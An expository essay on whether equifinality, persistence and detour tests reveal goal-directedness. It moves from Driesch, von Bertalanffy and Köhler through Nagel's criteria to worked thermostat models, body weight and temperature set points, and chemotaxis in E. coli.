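# Fixed feedback rules that pass equifinality and detour tests

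## What equifinality and detours were meant to show

A bacterium swimming in a dish with a little sugar at one spot usually ends up near the sugar, wherever it started. A person who finds a fence between herself and a door walks around the fence to the door. For more than a century, biologists, psychologists and philosophers have taken behavior like this as a sign that a system is pursuing a goal.

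The bacterium shows *equifinality*, which means that it reaches the same end state from different starting states. Philosophers of biology often call this plasticity. The person passes a *detour test*, in which something blocks the direct way to the end state and she has to get there another way. *Persistence* is closely related to both, and means returning to the course towards an end state after being pushed off it. If a jet of water spins the bacterium round, the bacterium is delayed but then works its way back towards the sugar.

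Very simple systems can do these things. A *fixed feedback rule* is an unchanging rule that sets a system's next action from what the system senses now, plus at most a few stored numbers. Each action changes what the system senses next, so the system responds to the effects of its own actions. The bacterium's rule is roughly "swim straight for longer while the sugar is getting stronger". Sugar is the *cue*, the outside signal to which the system responds, and the rule doesn't refer to any place in the dish.

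### Driesch's embryos and von Bertalanffy's answer

Equifinality first became a puzzle in the study of embryos. In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. This fitted his theory that the egg contains a complicated structure, which cell division parcels out among the cells. Three years later Hans Driesch tried much the same thing on sea urchins, shaking embryos at the two-cell stage until one cell died or the two separated. He expected half-embryos, and the surviving cell did begin like one, with eight cells arranged in a hemisphere where a normal embryo has sixteen. By the evening of the first day it had about two hundred cells and its rim had started to bend inwards. By the next morning it was a small, complete, hollow ball that could swim, and it became a complete larva,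 normal except for its size. A single cell from the four-cell stage could also become a complete larva. Driesch also squeezed eggs flat between glass plates, so that their nuclei ended up with the wrong neighbours, and again got normal larvae.

From this he argued that physics could not explain development. Suppose a machine inside the embryo, meaning some definite arrangement of parts in space, builds the larva. Any large enough piece of the embryo can build a whole larva, so any such piece must contain the complete machine. But the pieces can be taken from anywhere and they overlap, so each bit of tissue would have to serve as every part of a great many machines at once, which Driesch thought absurd. He also considered signals that spread from fixed points and fade with distance, but rejected them because they could not explain why a small embryo has all its parts in proportion. He concluded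 that development requires a factor peculiar to life, which he called *entelechy*, a term borrowed from Aristotle. The doctrine that life needs some such factor is *vitalism*.

The step from "no fixed layout of parts" to "no machine" is weak. If every cell carries the same complete rule and acts on what it senses of its neighbours, a cut removes some copies of the rule, but each remaining cell still has all of it.

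The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy accepted the facts and went after the physics. An open system is one that exchanges matter with its surroundings, as every living thing does, and as von Bertalanffy argued in *General System Theory* (1968), an open system that settles into a steady state must show equifinality. His clearest case is growth. An animal takes up material through a surface, which grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its weight *w*, and it breaks material down in proportion to the weight itself:

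d*w*/d*t* = *ηw*^(2/3) − *κw*

Here *η* and *κ* are constants for building up and breaking down. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at *w* = (*η*/*κ*)³, which does not depend on the starting weight. If *η*/*κ* is 6 (in units that give grams), animals that start at 1 gram and 100 grams both end at 216 grams. Von Bertalanffy illustrated this with rats that had stopped growing on the fiftieth day because of a vitamin deficiency. Once they had a normal diet again, they reached the normal final weight.

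That refutes Driesch's claim that equifinality breaks physical law. It doesn't show how the rat catches up, because a rat that somehow stored a target weight and grew until it reached that weight could produce the same curve.

Von Bertalanffy contrasted open systems with closed ones, in which, he held, the start always determines the finish. The planets' current positions determine their later ones, and the final mixture in a sealed flask depends on what went in. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, an online dictionary entry, he therefore thought equifinality could distinguish organisms from physical devices, a distinction that computer models have since blurred. But the distinction was never that sharp, since a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also ends in one place from many starts, and it takes in no matter on the way. To his credit, von Bertalanffy did keep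 equifinality separate from feedback. Thermostats and homing missiles need a sensor, a controller, and some path by which the result of the action gets back to the sensor, while his growing animal needs only two opposing processes.

### Köhler's fences

The detour came into the argument from psychology. Between 1913 and 1917 the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied a small group of chimpanzees on Tenerife. His book *The Mentality of Apes* (1925) opens by explaining why he put obstacles in their way. An animal that sees food and goes straight to it does not need intelligence, he argued, because the direct route follows from how its body works. We start to speak of intelligence when circumstances block the direct route and the animal takes a roundabout one. So he blocked the direct path, left another open, and let the animal see the whole layout from the start.

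Chimpanzees solved the simplest version so readily that it revealed little about them, and Köhler tried it on other subjects for comparison. He led a dog into a blind alley two metres long, between a house wall and a fence, with a railing across the end. When he put food down beyond the railing, she seemed to hesitate, then turned round and ran out of the alley and round the fence in one smooth curve. At a wire fence, she did equally well when the food landed some distance beyond it. But when he dropped the food just outside the wire, directly in front of her, she stayed there, pushing her nose at the fence again and again. The same dog passed or failed at the same fence depending on where the food lay, so it is hard to treat a pass as a fixed property of the animal.

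A girl of fifteen months, facing a partition with something attractive behind it, first pushed against it, looked slowly around, laughed, and trotted round the corner. Hens did much worse, rushing to and fro along the wire until some happened to reach a place where the way round was short. One hen would then dash round the end while another went on zigzagging.

Köhler had to say what counts as a solution because a hen that succeeds by luck finishes in the same place as a clever dog. He judged by the form of the movement. A genuine solution, he wrote, is one continuous run right up to the objective, often after a visible jolt when the animal stops and turns. A chance solution consists of separate starts and stops that form the right path only when put together on a plan of the ground. He knew physiologists had found that frogs without brains still avoid obstacles, but he thought this irrelevant,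 because dodging an obstacle in one's line of motion differs from going a long way round it to reach something on the other side. He also distinguished mazes from his own experiments, because an animal that cannot survey a maze can only get out by chance the first time. People commonly score detour tests by arrival alone, which omits these precautions.

One of Köhler's experiments used a window instead of a fence. He took a chimpanzee called Sultan into a room with a high window, threw a banana out while Sultan watched, and closed the shutter. By the time Köhler turned round, Sultan was already on his way through the door, down the corridor and out to the ground below the window. The dog did much the same. She jumped once at the closed pane, stood for a moment, then ran out of the door and round the house to the food. Neither animal could see the food when it set off, so something inside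 the animal had to represent it. The evidence is limited to a handful of trials with animals that knew the buildings well, and a habit of running outside whenever food goes out of the window would produce the same behaviour. Still, reaching food that is out of sight is a different kind of achievement from steering by a cue that is present throughout.

Other researchers also took up detour problems. According to Kressley (2006), the Gestalt psychologist Mathilde Hertz used them with numerous species and credited Köhler's work as her inspiration.

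### Turning the signs into criteria

In the 1940s several writers tried to turn these signs into a definition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to restore the word "purpose" to science by tying it to engineering. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where a plane would be when a shell reached it. The three call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, because its hands head for no final condition, and neither does a gun, because one can fire it at random.

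They then proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. Signals from the goal must at some time direct the behaviour, and the correction must oppose the error, which is the gap between the present state and the final one. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by that error. They listed a frog that snaps at a fly too fast to correct its aim as an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim. An amoeba that follows the source to which it reacts behaves teleologically without predicting where the source is going, while a cat predicts where the mouse will be and runs there. A machine that uses feedback to steer by a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, and swing wider each time until it misses. They compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and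 more as a glass of water nears the mouth.

By this standard, the sugar-seeking bacterium has a purpose, and so would a very simple robot. Rosenblueth and colleagues were content with that because they wanted one analysis for both machines and organisms.

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell wanted the opposite. In a 1945 chapter, which the magazine *In Context* reissued as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), he listed the marks that distinguish living activity from everything else. Such activity stops when it reaches its goal and usually continues if it does not. It may switch methods, it can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, and conditions limit it without determining it. Russell saw the problem with using the same goal reached from different beginnings as a mark of living activity. He conceded that a stone rolls downhill until it reaches the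 bottom, and that an unstable system may reach the same stable equilibrium from different starting points. So he rested his case on active persistence and the use of alternative means.

Russell's own examples show how far a rule can go towards meeting that standard. A northern flicker, a woodpecker that commonly lays five to nine eggs, laid 71 in 73 days when an observer took one each day and left one in the nest. The rule "lay another while the nest holds too few" would produce this persistence. The behaviour of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, is harder to explain with a rule. When a stream of irritating particles reaches it, it bends away. If that fails, it reverses the beat of its cilia, the fine hairs that drive water past it. Then it contracts into its tube, and finally it breaks loose and swims off. Russell thought this involved something like a practical judgment. But a short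 list of responses, with a stored trace of which ones have already failed, would account for most of it, even though *Stentor* sometimes changes the order.

Philosophers then tried to state the marks without words like "effort". Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces these attempts from Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) through R. B. Braithwaite (1953) to Ernest Nagel (1961). Braithwaite described a pattern of behaviour in which systems of a certain kind reach an outcome by various causal paths and despite various disturbances. Nagel called such systems directively organised. In Tugby's summary, a system has a goal if it is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. A system is persistent if it makes a compensating change when a disturbance would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel's standard example is the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90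 per cent.

The marble in the bowl was a problem for this definition too. To solve it, Sommerhoff added a condition called orthogonality, which Nagel adopted. Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that the condition is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law, though he finds it somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the compensation must be able to vary independently. In a bowl they cannot, because the marble's displacement alone determines the force that pulls it back.

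Philosophers began to object to such criteria early on, among them Taylor in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Even apart from these objections, the definition includes a great deal. A bacterium meets it, because the bacterium compensates when something turns it around, and its swimming direction and the position of the sugar vary independently.

### What fixes the end state

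Three different things can fix where a system ends up, and the criteria above run them together.

The first is a balance of forces or flows. Von Bertalanffy's 216 grams is a *settling point*, the weight at which opposing flows balance. No term in the equation represents that weight or compares the current weight with it, and the final weight changes only if the flows do.

An outside cue can instead determine where the system ends up, as the source does for the amoeba and the ship does for the torpedo. In such cases, the "error" of Rosenblueth and colleagues may be something an observer works out from above, with no counterpart inside the system.

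Or the system may hold an *explicit target*, a separate internal variable that represents the end state and that the system compares with its present state. The simplest example is a *set point*, a single stored value such as the temperature set on a thermostat. The difference between the stored and sensed values drives the system's action. A fixed feedback rule may include a set point, so a system can have both a fixed rule and an explicit target.

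Two drivers going to the same party illustrate the difference between a cue and a target. One follows a friend's car, and the other has typed the address into a satnav. Both can arrive from different starting points and get round a closed road. A *cue shift* moves the outside signal to see whether behaviour follows it. If the friend turns off to buy petrol, the first driver follows and the second drives on to the party. A *target shift* changes only the explicit target, to see whether behaviour reorganises around the new end state. If a passenger changes the satnav address to a house two streets away, the second driver heads there from wherever she is. This test can't be applied to the first driver, who has no address to change.

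Biologists have long been able to run cue-shift experiments. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that experiments with artificial lamps could show that they aim at constant light, though the benefit they get is a steady oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely escape from predators but agrees that light is the main cue. Such experiments can reveal which signal the plankton follow, but to learn whether they compare the light with a stored brightness, an experimenter would have to find the stored value and alter it under the same lamp.

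Starting the plankton at many depths, or putting a barrier in their way, would also not show whether they have an explicit target. Both tests measure whether the system reaches the end state, which it can do with or without such a target. If fixed feedback rules pass both tests, it is unclear what else the tests measure.

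## A thermostat, a ball in a bowl and a room with a constant heater

A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. A room with a thermostat ends up at much the same temperature whether it was at 5 degrees or 15 when the heating came on. A room with no thermostat, only an electric heater that gives out the same amount of heat all day, also settles at one temperature. A warm room loses heat faster than a cool one, so the temperature climbs until the room loses as much heat as the heater supplies. If the room starts out hotter, it loses more heat than the heater supplies and cools to the same temperature.

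All three are equifinal. They are also persistent, since the marble rolls back after a nudge and both rooms return to their earlier temperature after someone opens a window for five minutes. But only the thermostat contains anything that represents the end state, while the marble and the constant heater just have settling points.

### Nagel and the marble

Nagel wanted a definition that included the thermostat and excluded the ball. According to Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), he excluded the ball because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to each other. A steam engine with a Watt governor has such a mechanism. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. As it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows it down. Nagel pointed out that if you disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread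 of the arms. Only the linkage makes one depend on the other, not a law of nature. Orthogonality requires this independence, and the bowl has no second part that could provide it.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, finds it unclear which variables Nagel thought must be independent, and tests several readings on pendulums. An ordinary pendulum settles at the bottom of its swing and, like the marble, has no goal. If a system needs only two independent variables, a bob on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. If those forces must also work together, the magnetic pendulum no longer qualifies, but neither does Nagel's own example of the water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles respond to the blood separately. If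 the disturbance must be independent of the compensation, nearly every working goal-directed system fails, since compensating means matching the disturbance.

In his later version, Nagel requires the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, to produce the match. Bedau replies that the bowl meets this requirement too, because nothing pushes the marble back if you shatter the bowl.

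That defeats Nagel's wording, but the thermostat still differs from the bowl. If you cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater, you have a working thermometer and a working heater, which can now run at any level at any temperature. The bowl has no such connection to cut, so you can change how it responds to the marble's position only by changing the thing that pushes the marble. The room with the constant heater is like the bowl in this respect, even though it contains a machine. Its temperature returns because heat leaks through the walls at a rate that depends on the temperature by physical law, while the heater's output stays the same.

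Bedau concludes that no condition on causal structure will work and that the marble lacks value. A governor benefits the people who use the engine, and if an animal's organ of balance were a marble in a bowl, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system. This may be a good account of how people use the word "goal". But we can't use it to determine whether anything inside a system stands for the end state, because on Bedau's account the marble moves the same way before and after it acquires a use.

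Another response is to count the marble as goal-directed. In *Teleology*, Tugby asks why Nagel, who accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees, did not assign the marble a low degree. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel calls it at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Nagel noted that people before Newton thought falling bodies were heading for their natural places.

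### Three ways to run a heater

The difference between the two rooms becomes clear when the weather changes. Let *T* be the room temperature, *T*ₒ the temperature outside and *S* the set point on the dial, and measure time in hours. For the room with a thermostat, take

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − *T*ₒ) + 0.9(*S* − *T*)

The first term is the leak. For every degree by which the room is warmer than the outside, it loses a tenth of a degree an hour. The second term is the heating, which supplies 0.9 degrees an hour for every degree by which the room is below the set point. Engineers call this *proportional control*, because the action is proportional to the error. (Above the set point the second term is negative, so the machine has to be able to cool as well as heat.)

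The room settles when the two terms cancel, at *T* = 0.1*T*ₒ + 0.9*S*. With the dial at 20 and 0 degrees outside, that is 18. If the outside temperature drops to −10, the room settles at 17. Now replace the controller with a constant heater that adds 1.8 degrees an hour:

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − *T*ₒ) + 1.8

This room always settles 18 degrees above the outside temperature, so it settles at 18 when it is 0 outside, the same as the controlled room, but at 8 when it is −10. At 0 outside, the two heaters use the same power, because 0.9 × (20 − 18) is also 1.8. At −10, the controller raises its output to 2.7 and the constant heater stays at 1.8.

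The controlled room never reaches 20, because a proportional controller heats only when there is an error. If the room got to 20, the heating would stop and the room would cool. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, discusses a fly with the same limitation. Inside a rotating striped drum, the fly turns with the drum but always a little more slowly. A textbook explanation is that the slip between fly and drum drives the turning, so a fly that caught up completely would stop turning.

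*Integral control* removes the leftover error by adding up past errors. Give the controller a stored number *u*, the extra heat it is currently supplying, and let *u* grow for as long as the room is too cold and shrink for as long as it is too warm:

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − *T*ₒ) + 0.9(*S* − *T*) + *u*

d*u*/d*t* = 0.2(*S* − *T*)

The room can settle only when *u* stops changing, which happens only when *T* equals *S*. So the room ends at exactly 20 in any weather the heater can handle. *u* settles at 2.0 when it is 0 degrees outside and at 3.0 when it is −10. If the outside temperature suddenly falls from 0 to −10, the room cools by about three quarters of a degree over two hours, then climbs back to 20 as *u* builds up. A controller that adds up errors too quickly will overshoot, which happens in this room if the 0.2 is raised above 0.25.

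Integral control also works when parts wear out. If the proportional heater weakens, so that 0.9 becomes 0.4, the room without *u* settles at 16 instead of 18. With *u* it still reaches 20. Staddon's *Direct Orientation and Feedback* describes a similar case in some animals, which steer towards a light by turning until both eyes receive the same amount of it. If the rate of turning is proportional to the difference between the eyes, the heading is the running total of past differences, and the animal can stop turning only when the difference is zero. Immobilising or removing some of its legs slows it down, but it still ends up facing the light. Bacteria also use integral feedback to adjust to the background level of a chemical.

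Most household thermostats are simpler than either of these, because they only switch the heater on and off. Suppose the heater adds 4 degrees an hour when it is on, and the thermostat turns it on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. When it is 0 outside, the heater is on for about 30 minutes and off for about 30. At −10, it is on for an hour and off for 20 minutes. The temperature keeps moving within the same one-degree band, and the timing changes with the weather. Between the two switching points, the system has to store whether the heater is on.

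| | 0 degrees outside | −10 degrees outside | Average heat supplied (degrees per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant heater | 18 | 8 | 1.8, then 1.8 |
| Proportional control, set to 20 | 18 | 17 | 1.8, then 2.7 |
| Proportional and integral control, set to 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.0, then 3.0 |
| On-off thermostat, set to 20 | 19.5 to 20.5 | 19.5 to 20.5 | 2.0, then 3.0 |

### Why watching is not enough

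Put *S* = 20 and *T*ₒ = 0 into the equation for proportional control and it collapses to

d*T*/d*t* = 18 − *T*

The same equation describes a room that has no heating, leaks heat ten times as fast, and stands where it is 18 degrees outside. If both rooms start at 10 degrees, both are at 15.1 after one hour and 17.6 after three, and they recover from an open window at the same rate. A record of the indoor temperature, however long or detailed, cannot show which room has a set point.

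The same goes for any score calculated from such a record. Lee and McShea define persistence as how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards its goal after a disturbance, and plasticity as how much farther it travels to the goal than a system that goes straight there. They suggest that their measures would also work for the temperature of a house. But the heated room and the leaky one would get identical scores. Lee and McShea don't offer the measures as a way to decide which systems are goal-directed, and these identical scores are a good reason not to use them for that.

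A faster approach isn't a sign of control either, because the leaky room warms up just as fast as the room with the thermostat. The room with the constant heater takes far longer, reaching only 12.1 degrees after three hours.

A change in the weather does distinguish the controlled room from the leaky one. If it becomes 10 degrees colder outside, the controlled room cools by 1 degree and the leaky room by 10. A small extra heater that adds 1 degree an hour doesn't distinguish them, because the equation for both becomes d*T*/d*t* = 19 − *T* and both rise from 18 to 19. It does distinguish the controlled room from the room with the constant heater, which rises to 28.

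Turning the thermostat's dial is a target shift. With the dial at 25 and the weather unchanged, the controlled room settles at 22.5. The leaky room has no such dial. Its constant heater may have a power knob, and turning that up also raises the room's final temperature, but the knob doesn't set a temperature. On a cold night, the room still cools by as much as the air outside does.

Even shifting the target requires some knowledge of the parts. The heating term 0.9(20 − *T*) equals 18 − 0.9*T*, which describes a heater that gives 18 degrees an hour in a room at 0 °C and 0.9 less for each degree the room warms. Some heating elements behave a little like this because their electrical resistance rises as they get hotter. Such a heater responds to every disturbance just as the proportional controller does, but no part of it stores the number 20 or subtracts one temperature from another. Knowing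 that a system has a set point requires finding the part that holds it, or at least changing the set point without changing anything else.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The American engineer William T. Powers, who applied control theory to behaviour in general in the 1970s, argued that animals, though they have no dials, compare what they sense with internal reference values and act to reduce the difference. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, uses a car's cruise control to show what follows from this. The device senses only the car's speed, so it has no information about hills, headwinds or a trailer, but it compensates for all of them. The driver can predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will use, because the device holds the speed steady by varying the fuel.

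The *test for the controlled variable* looks for this pattern. Applied to the heated room, it goes like this:

1. Guess which variable the system controls, for instance the temperature of the air in the room.
2. Work out what a disturbance would do to that variable if nothing opposed it. With the heater's output fixed, a fall of 10 degrees outside should cool the room by 10 degrees.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the result. If the room cools by the full 10 degrees, the guess was wrong. In fact it cools by 1.
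4. Find out what opposed the disturbance. Here the heat supply rose from 1.8 to 2.7 degrees an hour.
5. Try rival variables that usually go along with the first. Warm the thermostat with a lamp, and the heating drops while the room gets colder. So the system controls the temperature at the sensor, and the temperature of the room only as far as the two agree.

Yin gives the example of a man who gets tired carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room. If he is carrying it to get tired, he will resist an offer to move it for him. If he wants the sofa in the living room, he will accept the offer, and he will resist if somebody carries it back to the truck.

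Some results of the test are surprising. A frog whose spinal cord no longer connects to its brain will still wipe an irritant off its foreleg with its hind leg. When experimenters moved the foreleg, the hind leg still reached the irritant, although the irritant was on the same patch of skin and a fixed response would have missed. In one of Yin's own experiments, six hungry rats pressed a lever for food pellets. When the average number of presses needed for a pellet rose from 5 to 20, the rats pressed faster and earned roughly the same number of pellets per hour. Yin concludes that the rats control their rate of reward.

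Rats may well have a stored target rate of reward, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. If hunger makes a rat press and food reduces hunger, then a rat whose pellets arrive more slowly gets hungrier and presses faster, and the rate of reward goes most of the way back up. That is negative feedback without a reference value, like the heater that weakens as it warms. The test shows which variable a system keeps steady and how strongly, but not whether it does so by comparing that variable with a target.

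It can also miss control that is there. Yin notes that a pigeon in a hurricane may move much like a rock of the same mass, because the wind is too strong for it. The on-off thermostat can keep the room at most 40 degrees warmer than the outside. At −25 its heater runs all the time and the room sits at 15, just as it would with a constant heater. Anyone who tested it only on such nights would find no control, and couldn't learn from its behaviour that its target was 20. Tugby discusses the general problem that a system which fails doesn't show what it was trying to reach, and a proposed answer, that the position of the dial represents the target. He doubts that a thermostat can literally represent anything, and whether it counts as an agent is a further question, but the dial does at least show which temperature the machine was working towards.

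Yin also argues that a pendulum differs from a control system in its source of energy. The disturbance supplies the energy that brings a pendulum back, while an animal uses energy from food. This criterion excludes the marble but not the constant heater, which warms a chilled room with mains power and has no set point. Yin's other criterion works better. A pendulum's displacement is enough to predict the force that corrects it, but predicting what a thermostat will do also requires knowing its setting.

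### Does body weight have a set point?

Many adults stay at about the same weight for years without counting calories. People came to think the body regulates its fat because, over long periods, the energy they take in closely matches the energy they use, and the level of fat seems to resist disturbance (Speakman and colleagues, 2011, *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*). On the set point model, the brain holds a preset level of fat, receives a signal of how much there is, and adjusts hunger and energy use to close the gap. A good candidate for the signal is leptin, a hormone that fat cells release and the brain senses. *Sex matters*, a review of the biology of fat tissue, describes leptin as a potential mediator of the set point, and finds that the model explains most of the biology of body fat but has trouble accommodating social influences.

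The rival explanation is that weight settles where the calories burned match the calories eaten. Suppose somebody eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and burns 30 for each kilogram of body weight. Their weight will settle at 80 kilograms, because 80 × 30 = 2,400. If they diet down to 70 and then go back to their old meals, they will return to 80, though nothing in the body stores that number. On 2,700 kilocalories a day they would settle at 90. The model is the same as von Bertalanffy's for a growing animal, with somewhat different terms. People often take regaining weight after a diet as evidence of a set point, but it would happen without one, just as a room with a constant heater warms back up to its old temperature without a thermostat.

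In 1977 Wirtshafter and Davis made a more careful case of this kind. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on influential papers about eating, they pointed out that negative feedback could regulate weight with or without a set point. They preferred the settling point because it is simpler. They also said that a set point for weight would have to be a process in the nervous system, so only the discovery of that process could justify believing in it. Forty years later, according to the retrospective, nobody had discovered it. Leptin isn't that discovery, because feedback without a set point also needs some signal of how much fat there is. A set point also requires a stored level and a process that compares the signal with it, and neither has been found.

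Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, also point to the worldwide rise in obesity. If bodies kept weight at a fixed level, it is hard to see why so many people became heavier within a few decades. A settling point, however, ought to rise when food becomes more plentiful, just as a room with a constant heater gets warmer when the weather does. This is strong evidence against tight control at a fixed level but weaker evidence against set points in general, because a proportional controller also lets weight shift a little under a lasting disturbance, and a weak one lets it shift a lot.

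The set point may also move. *Fatness and fitness*, which uses an evolutionary model, concludes that animals should have set points that adjust to current conditions, such as the season or the food supply. That is plausible, but it makes the idea harder to test, because a set point that moves with the food supply will fit almost any history of weight gain unless somebody can measure it independently.

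The dual intervention point model, one of two alternatives put forward by Speakman and colleagues, is a compromise in which the body acts only when fat falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one. Between those limits, the environment determines how much fat a person carries. The model works rather like an on-off thermostat with a very wide band. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, a 2018 review, found no consensus among the three models and noted that all of them came from animal data. It also suggested that biological control of weight is unlikely to become apparent in people who live in affluent societies. If so, studies of people who can eat whatever they like may miss that control, just as a test of a thermostat could on a night too cold for the heater to keep up.

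### Does body temperature have one?

Body temperature looks like an easier case, since a healthy person stays close to 37 degrees in very different weather. Constant heating can't explain that. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat*, a 2020 review, restates the standard view that a thermostat in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, compares the body's temperature with one stored value.

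In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, Imeri (2017) explains that the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky persuaded him to change the slides he used to teach medical students in Milan. Romanovsky's view was that each defence against heat or cold may run on its own loop, with its own sensors and threshold. The loops affect one another because they all change the same body temperature, and no central controller needs to coordinate them. Defences that use little energy, such as narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, start after a small drop in body temperature. Shivering, which uses much more energy, starts only after a larger drop. The different thresholds are enough to produce this order without a plan.

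Suppose one controller pulls the body towards 36 degrees and another pulls it towards 38 with equal strength. The body settles at 37, although neither controller has 37 as its target. If the first controller's target rises to 37, the body settles at 37.5. On this view, 37 degrees is a balance point that results from the controllers' set points. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a review from July 2026, gives a similar account, in which each defence has a threshold that may be called its set point and the overall balance emerges from these thresholds. To that extent, the dispute is about the number and location of the set points.

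An electronic device from 2023 also falls between the two descriptions. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* describes how it uses heat-sensitive artificial neurons to hold a metal plate at a steady temperature. That temperature emerges from how the neurons and the plate affect each other, without anyone entering it, and is hard to work out in advance. But the designers can change it by adjusting the strength of the connections between the neurons, without altering the heating element.

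Fever seems to support a single set point. A feverish patient shivers under blankets while already hot, as if the set point had risen, whereas an overheated marathon runner sweats. Imeri points out that separate loops can explain this too, if illness raises their thresholds. A single set point is the simpler explanation because it requires one change instead of several, though one chemical signal could reach all the loops.

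Experiments with *ob/ob* mice come closer to deciding between the models. These mice can't make leptin, and their bodies stay 1.5 to 2 degrees cooler than those of normal mice. If a single, lower set point controlled all their responses to temperature, they should also choose cooler places to be. *Leptin*, a review of whether the hormone makes the body produce heat, describes studies that tested this by letting the mice move around a metal tunnel that was warm at one end and cool at the other. In most of these studies, the *ob/ob* mice chose the same floor temperature as normal mice. The exception was a study in which the normal mice preferred unexpectedly low temperatures.

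## Bacteria climbing a chemical gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims with six to eight stiff filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight *run*. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell *tumbles*, ending up in about the same place but facing another way. In a liquid with nothing to attract or repel the cell, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to the review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*.

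The cell controls when it tumbles but not which way it faces afterward, and it tumbles later while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown observed this with a microscope that kept a single swimming cell in view. Runs up a gradient lasted longer than usual, and runs down it lasted about as long as runs in plain liquid. According to *Chemotaxis When Bacteria Remember* (Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri, 2011), more recent experiments suggest that in weak gradients cells also shorten their downhill runs.

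The cell compares concentrations over time because it is too small to compare them across its own length. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that collisions with water molecules rotate the cell before it could detect a reliable difference between its two ends.

### From receptor to motor

Proteins called receptors sit in the cell's membrane in large clusters. The two commonest are Tar, which binds aspartate, and Tsr, which binds another amino acid, serine. When a cell swims into more aspartate, this happens:

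1. Aspartate binds to Tar, and an enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, becomes less active.
2. CheA's job is to attach phosphate to a small protein called CheY, so less CheY now carries phosphate.
3. CheY with phosphate makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. With less of it about, they go on turning counterclockwise and the run continues.
4. Another protein, CheZ, keeps stripping phosphate off CheY, so the motors respond to what the receptors bound a moment ago and not to old signals.

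With these steps alone, a cell would tumble less wherever there is more aspartate, and it would do badly. In simulations by Chatterjee and colleagues, cells that tumbled less when they had met a higher concentration a moment earlier gathered at the low-concentration end of the box. A cell that has just left a rich area keeps running for a while as if it were still there.

The real cell also has a slower process, in which the enzyme CheR adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, making CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of feedback control in bacterial chemotaxis*, say this takes between 1 and 30 seconds, whereas CheA responds to aspartate in less than a tenth of a second. Because the tags lag behind, they act as a short memory of recent concentrations.

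Experimenters have measured how far back this memory reaches by giving cells a brief pulse of attractant and recording a motor's response. The concentration about half a second ago does the most to prolong the run, the concentration about one and a half seconds ago does the most to end it, and concentrations more than about four seconds old have no effect. The two effects nearly cancel if the concentration has stayed the same, so the motor responds to changes in concentration.

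### What adaptation holds steady

If an experimenter suddenly adds aspartate to the liquid around a cell and leaves it there, the cell stops tumbling for a while and then returns to its old rate of tumbling. This return is *adaptation*. Micali, Colin and colleagues (2017), in *Drift and behavior of E. coli cells*, describe it with a simple equation. Let *A* be the activity of the receptors and their CheA, from 0 (all off) to 1 (all on), and let *m* be the number of methyl groups on a receptor. Then

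d*m*/d*t* = *γ*ᵣ(1 − *A*) − *γ*ᵦ*A*³

The first term represents CheR adding methyl groups to inactive receptors, and the second represents CheB removing them from active ones. Aspartate lowers *A* and methyl groups raise it.

The number of methyl groups stops changing when the two terms are equal, and the concentration of aspartate appears in neither. If *γ*ᵦ is 18 times *γ*ᵣ, the terms are equal when *A* is one third. If a dose of aspartate pushes *A* below one third, CheR works faster than CheB, and *m* rises until *A* is back at one third. So *m* adds up past errors, like the stored number *u* in the heated room. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that this is integral feedback.

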